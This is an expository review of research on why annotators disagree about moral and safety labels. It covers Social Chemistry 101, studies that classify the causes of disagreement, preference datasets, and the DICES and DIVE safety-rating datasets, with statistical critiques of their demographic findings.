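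The bias could also run the other way. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) explains that users can upvote a judgment they agree with, but Scruples counts only comments. If people who find their opinion already stated upvote it instead of repeating it, the tally will undercount the majority. BEST assumes that votes are independent and that the number of votes is unrelated to the verdict. Both assumptions are doubtful on a forum where a heated dispute may attract more comments.

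### What the Social Chemistry labels measure

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected moral rules instead of verdicts for *Social Chemistry 101*. They took 104,000 one-sentence situations from r/AmItheAsshole, a confessions forum, a collection of short stories and the advice column Dear Abby. Annotators then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb based on these situations, each combining a judgment with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Annotators also labelled each rule on 12 attributes, including its moral judgment, its legality and how many people would agree with it.

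The moral judgment label runs from "very bad" to "very good". Forbes and colleagues told annotators to use it to record the judgment already contained in the rule, not their own opinion. Someone who sees nothing wrong with running the blender early in the morning should still label it "bad", because the rule describes it as rude. When two annotators give different labels, they have read the rule differently, for example because one takes "rude" to mean "bad" and the other takes it to mean "very bad", and they may not disagree morally.

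Annotators could express doubts about a rule through a second label, anticipated agreement, for which they estimated what portion of people probably agree with the rule. The five options ranged from under 1% to over 90%. Because the label records estimates of public opinion, a spread in the labels is different from a spread in the annotators' own opinions. In an example from Wan and colleagues, five annotators assessed the rule that it is okay to have an abortion. Three called it controversial, one called it a common belief, and one thought people believe it only occasionally. The three who chose "controversial" agree that the public is split. If all five had chosen it, the dataset would show perfect agreement but would not record what any of them believed about abortion, one of the most divisive subjects in American politics.

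Annotators' own opinions may still influence their estimates. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often overestimate how many others share their views. An annotator who supports abortion might therefore expect more agreement with the rule than one who opposes it. Researchers cannot measure how strong this tendency is because Social Chemistry doesn't record the annotators' own positions.

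For a third label, cultural pressure, annotators report how much pressure they, or people they know, feel for or against an action. Two annotators can answer differently because they live in different communities, even if they hold the same moral view.

### The annotators' traits

After extensive screening, 137 annotators worked on the dataset. Of these, 55% were women, 89% were White, 7% were Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues tested whether annotators' traits affected their labels on a subset of 400 rules, each labelled by 50 people. Galarnyk and colleagues, who obtained the demographic records from the dataset's creators, count 100 annotators in this subset. Each therefore labelled about 200 of the 400 rules on average, so many annotators labelled the same rules.

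Forbes and colleagues held the action or the rule constant in their regression, so the coefficients compare people who judged the same material. They also standardized the traits, so each coefficient is the change in the label per standard deviation of the trait.

| Annotator trait | Expected agreement with the rule | Expected agreement with the judgment of the action | Cultural pressure | Moral judgment |
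|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | not significant | not significant |
| More urban home | 0.065 | 0.085 | not significant | not significant |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | not significant | not significant |
| More Democratic home state | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | not significant |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | not significant | 0.025 |
| Higher income | −0.027 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
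| Age | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Social class | not significant | not significant | not significant | not significant |

These effects are small. Women and men are about two standard deviations apart on a yes-or-no gender variable, so the largest coefficient implies a gap between them of roughly 0.2 steps on a five-step scale. If the labels on a typical item have a standard deviation of one step, gender explains about 1% of their variance. The five significant traits in that column would together explain about 3% if they were uncorrelated. Education is the only trait that significantly predicts the moral judgment label, and its effect is tiny, as expected for a label that annotators produce by transcribing. Forbes and colleagues also link this label to gender and age in their discussion, but their table does not support this.

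The statistical significance is also weaker than it looks. The model Forbes and colleagues describe controls for the items but has no separate baseline for each annotator, so it treats about 200 labels from one person as 200 independent observations of people like them. If annotators' personal averages had a standard deviation of half a step, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 annotators. The gender coefficient of 0.104 would then be borderline significant, and the next largest, 0.085, would not be significant. A few women who gave unusually generous labels could produce the apparent gender effect.

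For the regression, Forbes and colleagues scored each annotator's politics by how their home state had voted in the last four national elections, so a conservative in California counts as strongly Democratic. This probably makes any real political effect look weaker, and the scores may also reflect other differences between states. They do not list religion among the annotator traits.

Social Chemistry labels rules by moral foundation, meaning concerns such as care, authority and purity. The labels describe the rules, not the people judging them. For example, an annotator can mark a rule against copying exam answers as a matter of fairness even if they care little about fairness. The dataset therefore cannot show whether people with different moral values disagree.

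### Later analyses of Social Chemistry

Galarnyk and colleagues reused the 400 rules to compare annotators with language models. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032 for the human annotators' estimates of agreement. That value looks like an error, so it is not good evidence that people disagree about everything. With 50 labels per rule, alpha cannot fall much below −0.02, and it gets that low only when every rule receives the same mixture of labels. The annotators would have had to expect as much agreement with "It is good to be patient" as with rules about abortion.

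Galarnyk and colleagues' main finding was that the models' answers were closest to those of younger annotators and, for most models, wealthier ones. They tested 11 models from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current systems. It also does not show how much the groups of annotators differed from one another, because the study represented each group by its most common answer on each rule, which is unreliable for small groups. Only 11 of the annotators were aged 50 to 69, and on average about five or six of them labelled each rule.

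Wan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the share of annotators who would differ from the majority about a rule, first from the text alone and then with demographic information added. For Social Chemistry, the average squared error was 0.056 with text alone. Adding the traits of all the rule's annotators raised the error to between 0.065 and 0.073, while adding only one annotator's traits at a time lowered it to 0.009. Wan and colleagues conclude that demographic information helps predict disagreement.

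The results make that conclusion doubtful. One annotator's traits contain less information about a group's disagreement than the whole group's traits, so they should not improve the prediction so much more. Presenting one annotator at a time also turns each rule into several near-identical examples with the same correct answer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have helped. If copies of the same rule appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have learned the answer from the text and ignored the traits.

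Wan and colleagues also attached 140 invented demographic profiles to each of about 600 rules to see whether the predicted disagreement changed. For most Social Chemistry rules it stayed close to the level in the original data, which they take as a sign that the controversy lies in the text. Exceptions included "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family", where the original disagreement was 0.5 and the model predicted 0.04. But stable predictions are weak evidence for the item explanation, because the model had few examples of how some of the groups in the profiles respond. The profiles covered seven ethnic categories and four genders, while nearly nine in ten of the real annotators were White and almost all were men or women. The predictions might therefore have stayed the same even if the underrepresented groups would have disagreed.

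## What contested items have in common

Wan and colleagues took stable predictions as a sign that controversy lies in the text. If it does, a careful reader should be able to recognize hard items before anyone labels them. Some researchers have read disputed items and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement, and others have tested whether features of a text predict a split vote. Most did not know which social groups the annotators belonged to, so they could identify contested items but could not show that an item is hard in the strict sense of dividing people within a single group.

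### Sorting disputed items by cause

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) studied tweets about covid-19, US elections and the Black Lives Matter movement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet offensive or not offensive. A linguist then read 2,574 tweets on which the crowdworkers had split three to two or four to one, and assigned a likely cause to each disagreement.

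| Cause | Typical signs in the tweet | Share of disputed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | A divisive topic, a swear word or a threat | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, a rhetorical question or reported speech | 20% |
| Missing information | A link or a "this" without its context, or unfamiliar slang | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | A plainly wrong label, such as "offensive" for a harmless line about art | under 1% |

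A second linguist independently classified 200 of the tweets, and the two linguists reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, which is moderate agreement. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, but each tweet is counted only under the cause that seemed most probable. Subjectivity, the largest category, overlapped most often with missing information, so extra context might settle some of its disagreements.

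The 66% for subjectivity is also the least reliable figure. The linguist inferred "personal bias" from a tweet's topic, without any data on the annotators' beliefs. For example, Sandri and colleagues suggest that the people who found attacks on Trump inoffensive were probably Biden supporters, but they did not know how anyone had voted. Xu and Jurgens object that this kind of inference treats the annotators' identity as a property of the item.

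The share for sloppy annotation probably underestimates carelessness. A careless label can be identified only when the right answer is obvious, so a careless label on a sarcastic tweet would count as ambiguity. The dataset's builders had also already excluded low-quality annotators.

The linguists also did not classify any tweets on which all five annotators agreed. Swearing and divisive topics may be just as common in those tweets, since the whole collection is about politics and the pandemic. Even among the disputed tweets, subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement in 66% of the three-to-two votes and 67% of the four-to-one votes, so the categories do little to distinguish a closely split tweet from one with a single dissenter.

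*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) applies the same categories to 692 posts, out of 1,580, that received different labels in different countries. The main causes were sarcasm and personal bias on divisive topics. Sarcasm counts as ambiguity in the text, but a joke about one country's politics may be obvious only to people who live there, which would make the disagreement an interaction between item and annotator.

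In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified the causes of disagreement in preference data, where annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. They used two datasets, MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of replies, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The shares of causes below add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

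| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
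| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with credit for partial matches, was 0.68 and 0.62.

In MultiPref, annotators disagreed over which of two refusals was better four times as often as they disagreed over whether to refuse. For example, one prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply explained that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and corrected the assumption. Annotators who agree that a model should not accept the premise can still disagree about how it should respond.

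Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their ten categories partly guarantee this result because none covers careless annotation, and "errors" refers only to mistakes in the replies. They also sorted only disputed pairs. Two replies often differ in length even when everyone prefers the same one, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the dispute.

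### Predicting disagreement from the text

A better test compares contested items with uncontested ones. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict the variance of annotators' ratings from a comment's text alone. On new comments, the best rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Most comments in the offensive-language and toxicity data had only about four or five ratings, too few to measure variance accurately, so the text may predict disagreement better than these correlations suggest.

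Models may predict disagreement from an item's text partly by recognizing severity. If every annotator rates a remark about the weather 0, a model that can identify harmless remarks can predict that their ratings will not vary. Ana and Carl's different thresholds mattered only for items of moderate severity, which is also where ratings spread most in PluriHarms, a dataset discussed later. The text would therefore help predict disagreement even if annotators differed only in strictness.

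The link between mentions of a social group and annotator disagreement also varies with severity. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), these mentions generally went with more disagreement, but with less among posts that the majority called hateful. The average disagreement score was 0.50 for the hateful posts and 0.13 for the rest. At least half of the rest produced no disagreement, presumably because many were plainly harmless.

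Variance alone does not show whether annotators form two opposed camps, so Zhang and Çöltekin also calculate an opposition index. It uses the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale:

opposition index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

One tweet condemns men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it 0, "not offensive", and two rated it 2, "offensive", which gives an index of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Some people may react to the quoted insults and others to the writer's intention. The models often underestimated the index for items like this. Some underestimation is expected, because uncertain predictions tend to fall near the average. Even so, the text helped least in predicting the index for items where annotators are most likely to split into opposed groups.

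Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2025), in *Is a bunch of words enough to detect disagreement in hateful content?*, looked for the parts of a text that signal disagreement by combining scores for individual words and phrases in context. They tested the method on four datasets about misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, and report that a few such elements can identify sentences that readers may perceive differently, without a large language model. According to FBK (2023), an Italian research institute involved in organizing the datasets, the annotators ranged from experts and specific demographic groups to Mechanical Turk workers. Cues learned from one pool may not work in another because a slang term, for example, confuses only people who do not know it.

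More general features of language have predicted disagreement less well. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them and 13 language models labelled every text. They tested six features: length, rare words, hedging, negation, pronouns with several possible referents, and defects such as typing errors. Only length significantly predicted disagreement among the three human annotators, who disagreed more about longer texts. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%, so the result needs replication.

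Nakamura and colleagues suspect that ambiguity depends on how a text relates to a particular coding rule. In one task, they judged whether parliamentary speeches contained emotive rhetoric, and their agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.02). A conventional expression of thanks is easy to understand, but it is unclear whether it counts as emotive.

### Unclear instructions

Unclear instructions can make an item look hard or make annotators look different. Suppose the instructions ask only whether a tweet is offensive. Ana calls any tweet that contains an insult offensive, while Ben applies the word only to tweets meant to insult someone. They will disagree about a tweet that quotes an insult without meaning to insult anyone, which will make it look like a hard item. They will also disagree about other tweets like it, which will look like a stable personal difference. Explaining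 in the instructions how to label quoted insults might remove both effects.

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply the dataset builder's rule. If the builder does not choose between them, some annotators may give their own opinion while others guess what the builder wants. Their labels then mix moral disagreement with different guesses about the task.

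Annotators can disagree little when they are given a precise rule. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a collection of test cases for hate-speech detectors, used explicit prescriptive instructions. In most of its languages, fewer than 5% of entries had an expert label that at least two-thirds of the annotators contradicted, but the rate exceeded 10% in Mandarin and French. Language experts attributed the vast majority of these cases to annotators not applying the instructions. However, the builders designed each entry to test a specific kind of statement, so the items may have been unusually clear. Annotators can also apply a rule correctly while disagreeing with it, so their agreement is not evidence that they share moral views.

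Written rules do not settle every case. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts read Greek, Italian and UK law and judged whether 100 hateful posts could be prosecuted. They still disagreed about which posts might incite violence, where defamation ends and hate speech begins, and how a post related to current events.

Changing the instructions while keeping the texts the same gives more direct evidence. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's rules with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among themselves (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though they had already seen the texts. They also randomly assigned crowdworkers to the old or new rules, which avoids that problem. On 20 texts, two crowdworkers' answers were about 13 percentage points less likely to differ under the new rules (95% confidence interval 3 to 23 points).

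These results concern a political classification task, so the effect on moral judgments may be smaller. They still cast doubt on a contrast in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), which introduced the tweets Sandri and colleagues sorted. That paper links unclear guidelines mainly with grammatical tasks, and emphasizes subjectivity, bias and ambiguity for social tasks such as detecting offensive language.

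Annotators' comments show how they interpret safety instructions. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 optional comments from a study in which 637 annotators rated AI-generated images and their prompts. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Some annotators saw a man covered in blood, while another pointed out that the prompt specified paint. The label may depend on whether an annotator considers the prompt. Oesterling and colleagues noted a similar problem with chatbot replies.

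Annotators also cited distorted faces, poor image quality and mismatches between the prompt and the picture as reasons for perceiving harm. Some harm ratings may therefore reflect how well the image was made rather than how dangerous it is. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how harmful they found an image and, separately, how harmful others would find it, and the ratings for others were higher. If the instructions don't specify whose reaction to rate, two people with identical views could answer differently.

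Only 16.8% of the ratings came with a comment, and a third of the annotators wrote none, so the explanations overrepresent people who had something to say. People may also be unaware of their reasons or reluctant to admit them. Some annotators in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a pilot study with 24 participants, did admit that they had felt tempted to rate a comment as negative when its writer's attitude opposed their own. This is more direct evidence for the subjectivity explanation than an inference from the topic, but it comes from informal conversations and does not show how many labels the temptation changed.

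### When models struggle with the same items

A classifier's mistakes on the items that divide people are weak evidence that the difficulty lies in the items. Sandri and colleagues found that a classifier generally did worse on tweets that split annotators three to two than on those that split them four to one, but they point out that the majority label in a close vote is rather arbitrary. A classifier would also do badly if the annotators had chosen labels at random.

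Nakamura and colleagues avoided gold labels by measuring how much the models disagreed. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the chance that two models' answers differed was about 8% when the three human annotators agreed and 25% when they split. Nakamura and colleagues also gave seven models 64 versions of each prompt. For every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest, changes in wording affected the answers more on texts that people disputed. In the same seven studies, the chance that two versions gave different answers with GPT-OSS-20B was 4% on texts people agreed on and 17% on disputed texts.

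Five subject specialists labelled texts from two of the studies. They agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Lack of expertise is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models both have difficulty with ambiguous texts and rules.

The conclusion would be stronger if the models' answers were independent of people's views and of one another. Models learn from text that people wrote, including both sides of political arguments. A clear statement about gun control could therefore divide models because it divides the public. The 13 models also come from only six developers and probably learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not 13 independent judgments.

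Conversely, a skewed pool of annotators can make a contested item look easy. Nakamura and colleagues were all doctoral students at Harvard, and developers may tune models on labels from similarly narrow pools. If neither pool represents the people who would object to a post, the human annotators and the models will agree about it. A dataset builder who recruited only from secular, self-expressive countries would have found no disagreement over the comment disparaging the Catholic Church that Saakyan and colleagues flagged as culturally sensitive.

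Models also fail to recognize many disputes. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of replies from MultiPref. It picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). They also tested standard reward models, which score replies to predict what people prefer. Using a small gap between these scores as a sign of dispute identified disputed pairs slightly worse than chance. Reward models trained to predict the spread of opinion did better. They ranked a disputed pair as more contested than an agreed one 62% of the time in MultiPref and 65% in HelpSteer2, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

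## Safety ratings by many annotators in DICES and later datasets

Nakamura and colleagues had three annotators for each text, and most safety datasets have three to five. That is too few to show whether social groups disagree about an item. Suppose a pool contains four ethnic groups of equal size, and five of its members are chosen at random to label each conversation. A given group will have no annotators on 24% of the conversations, and only 37% will have at least two from that group, the minimum needed to measure agreement within it. If two annotators come from one group and three from another, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their "unsafe" rates is about 90 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Researchers can combine thousands of items to find out whether a group is stricter on average, but if it is stricter on some items and more lenient on others, those differences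 cancel out.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected at least 60 labels for each of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In the DICES-350 part of the dataset, 25 White and 23 Black annotators labelled every conversation, which reduces the margin of error on the gap between the two groups' ratings to about 28 points. The "lynching tree" conversation comes from DICES-350, and its 34-point gap exceeds that margin. Gaps smaller than the margin on a single conversation are still hard to distinguish from chance.

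### The annotators and the conversations

All the conversations come from a corpus of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Annotators read up to five turns and judged the chatbot's last reply.

DICES-350 has a crossed design, in which all 123 US annotators labelled all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. They then removed 19 people for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues, who analysed the whole dataset, add that the first stage of screening also flagged people who disagreed unusually often with others. The researchers checked the flagged annotators by hand, but the screening may still have removed a few sincere dissenters.

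The remaining 104 annotators include 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. The combinations of age and ethnicity are less balanced. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same 104 people and lists only two White Millennials. One of the two papers reports 49 members of Generation Z, but the other's table adds up to 34.

DICES-990 covers the other 990 conversations. Its 173 annotators, 93 in India and 80 in the United States, each labelled only some of the conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 labels.

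### One "yes" makes a conversation unsafe

DICES-350 derives each annotator's overall safety label from their answers to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" makes the label "unsafe". If there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the label is "unsure". If all 16 answers are "no", the label is "safe". Just over 60% of the overall labels were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

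This rule can turn rare slips into frequent disagreement. Suppose annotators have a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question about a harmless conversation, and the slips are independent. Two annotators will then disagree on any one question about 4% of the time. Over 16 questions, each has a 28% chance of at least one slip, so their overall labels will differ 40% of the time. With the 24 questions used for DICES-990, the chance of at least one slip rises to 38%.

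Small differences in strictness grow in the same way. If Ana answers "yes" to 4% of questions and Ben to 1%, Ana will call 48% of conversations unsafe and Ben 15%. Real answers are probably correlated, which would weaken both effects. The rule can also hide disagreement, because two annotators both count as answering "unsafe" even if one objects to medical misinformation and the other to a celebrity endorsement. The dataset includes the separate answers, so analysts can check how much disagreement the rule creates.

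The crowd was more lenient than the experts, even though the rule favours "unsafe". Each conversation in DICES-350 has a gold label from an in-house trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts then verified. The gold label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

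Majority voting may explain part of this gap, since a conversation that 45% of annotators call unsafe can still count as safe. The experts also write the company's annotation guidelines, so they may have applied rules that the crowd did not know in detail. The 34% may reflect differences in training as well as judgment.

### Agreement within ethnic groups

If ethnicity explained most of the disagreement, people of the same ethnicity would agree with one another much more than the whole pool does. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured agreement within each ethnic group using Krippendorff's alpha, the average share of members who chose the group's most common label, and negentropy, which is higher when a group's labels are less divided.

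| Ethnic group | People | Krippendorff's alpha | Share choosing the group's most common label | Negentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 71.6% | 0.467 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 70.5% | 0.411 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 66.1% | 0.355 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 67.5% | 0.368 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 74.4% | 0.498 |

White annotators are tied for the lowest alpha but have the highest agreement on the other two measures. Alpha tends to be lower when one label is much more common than the other, and White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". A dataset builder who wants to know how often White annotators give the same label should use the second measure.

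Even the ethnic group with the most internal agreement has an alpha of only 0.215, so people of the same ethnicity disagree a great deal about which conversations are unsafe.

### The Group Association Index

A group's internal agreement means little without a comparison, because all annotators may agree on an easy task. GRASP is a framework for making that comparison. Its Group Association Index divides agreement within a group by agreement between the group and everyone else:

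index = in-group agreement / cross-group agreement

In-group agreement is usually measured with alpha, and cross-group agreement with a similar statistic that compares only pairs of one member and one outsider. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. A higher index means that the group shares a perspective to some extent, while a lower one means that members agree more with outsiders, perhaps because the group combines people with different views.

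Because labels from the same person are not independent, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators while leaving each person's labels unchanged, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. They count the result as significant if few of the random groups have an index as extreme as the real group's.

Of the 20 groups tested in DICES-350, six had an index that passed the 5% threshold. The groups were defined by age, gender, ethnicity, or ethnicity and gender together.

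| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

No age group passed, and neither did men or women as a whole. Some of the six results may be due to chance. The test counts extreme values in whichever direction the real index falls, so an irrelevant grouping has a 10% chance of passing, and about two of the 20 would pass by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only the index for White men remained significant, and it is based on nine people.

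On another measure, the majority label of White annotators as a whole matched that of all other annotators less often than the majority label of a random group of 25 would. This result held after the correction, and it matters for gold labels set by majority vote.

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that recruiters diversify first along the trait containing the group with the highest index, which in DICES-350 is the combination of ethnicity and gender. This advice favours traits that divide annotators into many small groups, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be large even when the groups don't differ. The index may also understate differences in strictness, because both of its components adjust for how often people use each label.

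A group may cohere on one task but not on another. In D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media comments for offensiveness, the index was 1.31 for annotators from North America, 1.36 for those from Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.22 for those from Western Europe. All three remained significant after the correction. Age also mattered, although it had not in DICES-350. Yet alpha within each region was only about 0.14, so annotators from the same region still often disagreed.

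### Strict and lenient individuals

Homan and colleagues fitted their multilevel models to 101,286 overall labels from 252 annotators. The models give each conversation and each annotator a separate baseline. The simplest model contains only these baselines, so it divides the variation in labels among conversations, annotators and everything else.

On the model's hidden scale, the conversation baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.89 and the annotator baselines about 0.85, compared with 1 for the residual. These figures are the logarithms of the published values, which are exponentiated. They imply that the baselines explain 60% of the variance, close to the 59% that Homan and colleagues report.

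Conversations therefore account for about 32% of the variance, annotators for 28% and the residual for 40%. The conversation share reflects differences in severity between conversations and does not contribute to disagreement. Of the variance within a conversation, about 42% comes from some annotators being stricter than others across all conversations. The other 58% is a mix of item-annotator interactions and error. The any-"yes" rule may have increased the annotator share by magnifying small differences in strictness.

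Recorded traits explain only part of this strictness. In the most detailed model of all 1,340 conversations, the annotator baselines still have a standard deviation of about 0.81, and their variance is only 8% lower than in the simplest model. Homan and colleagues report that the recorded traits and the round of data collection account for almost 30% of the total variance by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% drop. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also describes the demographic signal in DICES as weak.

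Homan and colleagues compared models with and without demographics by estimating how well each would predict labels it had not seen, using a score that is better the closer it is to zero. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and collection round improved the score from −56,412 to −47,374, but most of this improvement is probably an artefact. The score is a sum over labels, so it moves towards zero when a model covers fewer of them. Regression software normally drops people with missing data, and 44 of the 252 annotators had not reported their ethnicity, so the model with demographics probably covered fewer labels. Besides, an annotator's age or gender adds little to a model's predictions when the model already has about 400 labels from that person.

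Comparing models that include the same traits is fairer. Letting the effect of ethnicity vary with gender, age, education and collection round improved the score by only 25 points. Experts had also rated the degree of harm in 656 conversations, from "benign" to "extreme". For these conversations, adding interactions between ethnicity and the other predictors improved the score by 6 points, while giving each annotator a separate sensitivity to harm improved it by 39. The table gives no margins of error for these differences, but they suggest that individuals vary in how strongly they react to more harmful conversations, and that ethnicity explains little of this variation.

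### Which combinations of traits mattered

Homan and colleagues emphasize intersectional effects, in which the effect of one trait depends on another. East Asian women were less likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely. The evidence is stronger for East Asian women. The odds ratio for the interaction between gender and being East Asian is 0.47 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.93), where 1 means no interaction. For gender and being South Asian, it is 1.56 (0.87 to 2.83), an interval that includes 1.

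They also conclude that ethnicity has no clear effect by itself. This conclusion depends on how one reads a model with interactions, where the South Asian coefficient describes only men in the first round of collection. The model without interactions shows clear differences from White annotators. The odds ratio for a less safe label is 3.1 for South Asian annotators (interval 2.2 to 4.4), 2.3 for Indigenous annotators (1.2 to 4.2) and 0.53 for East Asian annotators (0.36 to 0.77). Some of the South Asian difference may be a difference between countries, because two of the three rounds recruited in both India and the United States and the models include no term for country.

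Younger annotators were more likely to choose "unsafe", according to both the coefficients and the discussion, although one passage in the paper states the opposite. This result is consistent with the permutation tests in DICES-350, which found no significant index for any age group, because young people can be stricter on average without agreeing with one another about which conversations are unsafe.

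Every ethnic group rated more harmful conversations "unsafe" more often, but the size of the increase differed. For Indigenous women of average age and education, the model's estimated chance of an "unsafe" label rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White women, the increase is only 11 percentage points. This is a group-level interaction between item and annotator, but the Indigenous category contains just ten people, from communities as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

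The claim that education matters only for Indigenous annotators rests on an even smaller group. Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were 3.1 times more likely to call content unsafe, with an interval of 0.8 to 15.7. When the ten people are divided by education, one or two unusually strict annotators could produce this result.

### DIVE and disagreement about images

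Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to AI-generated images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs rated by 637 annotators, or 636 in a later count by Saakyan and colleagues. The annotators are spread roughly evenly across 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale of harm, so each pair has about 32 ratings. The comments that Wang and colleagues analysed come from this dataset.

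Alpha was 0.24, but this is weak evidence of how often people disagree over images in general, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to pairs whose earlier labels were most evenly split. Each pair in the collection they started from had six of these labels, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from annotators trained in safety policy.

That selection also complicates a comparison with the trained annotators. Rastogi and colleagues found that the trained annotators' majority often missed bias that the larger pool considered harmful. If three of the six earlier labels are "unsafe", including the submitter's, then only two of the five trained annotators said "unsafe" and their majority label is "safe". The researchers favoured such pairs, so their finding partly results from how they selected the data.

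Differences between social groups were statistically significant but small. If a Black and a White annotator rate how harmful they personally find an image, the Black annotator has a 57% chance of giving the higher rating, where 50% means no difference. The chance is 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X. If the ratings were normally distributed, 57% would mean that the gap between two equal-sized groups explains about 1.5% of the variance in their ratings. The gaps were smaller when annotators estimated how harmful others would find the image.

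Rastogi and colleagues also calculated the Group Association Index, which was 1.12 for Black annotators, 1.30 for Black Millennials and about 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. Only these groups' indices remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is broader evidence of a shared perspective than in DICES-350, where the one group that remained significant had nine members. But each image has only about two ratings from each combination of age and ethnicity, so the estimate of agreement within such a group depends on roughly one pair of people per image.

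To see whether group differences would change safety decisions, Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and compared the verdicts. They repeated this 100 times and counted the image if the group's panel called it unsafe and the other panel called it safe in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images in the bias category, 24 to 28 (about 6%) met this criterion for each of the South Asian, Latine and Black groups.

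The 100 repetitions protect against chance less than they seem to, because an image has only about six ratings from each ethnic group and each draw of five uses mostly the same people. New annotators from the same group might flag different images.

### Traits that the datasets leave out

Neither DICES nor DIVE recorded annotators' politics or religion. The survey behind DICES asked about ethnicity, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, while DIVE recorded ethnicity, gender and age. Saakyan and colleagues used country information from DICES-990 and DIVE to compare cultural zones. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses DICES-990 to test language models, groups that dataset's annotators by country, age, gender and education.

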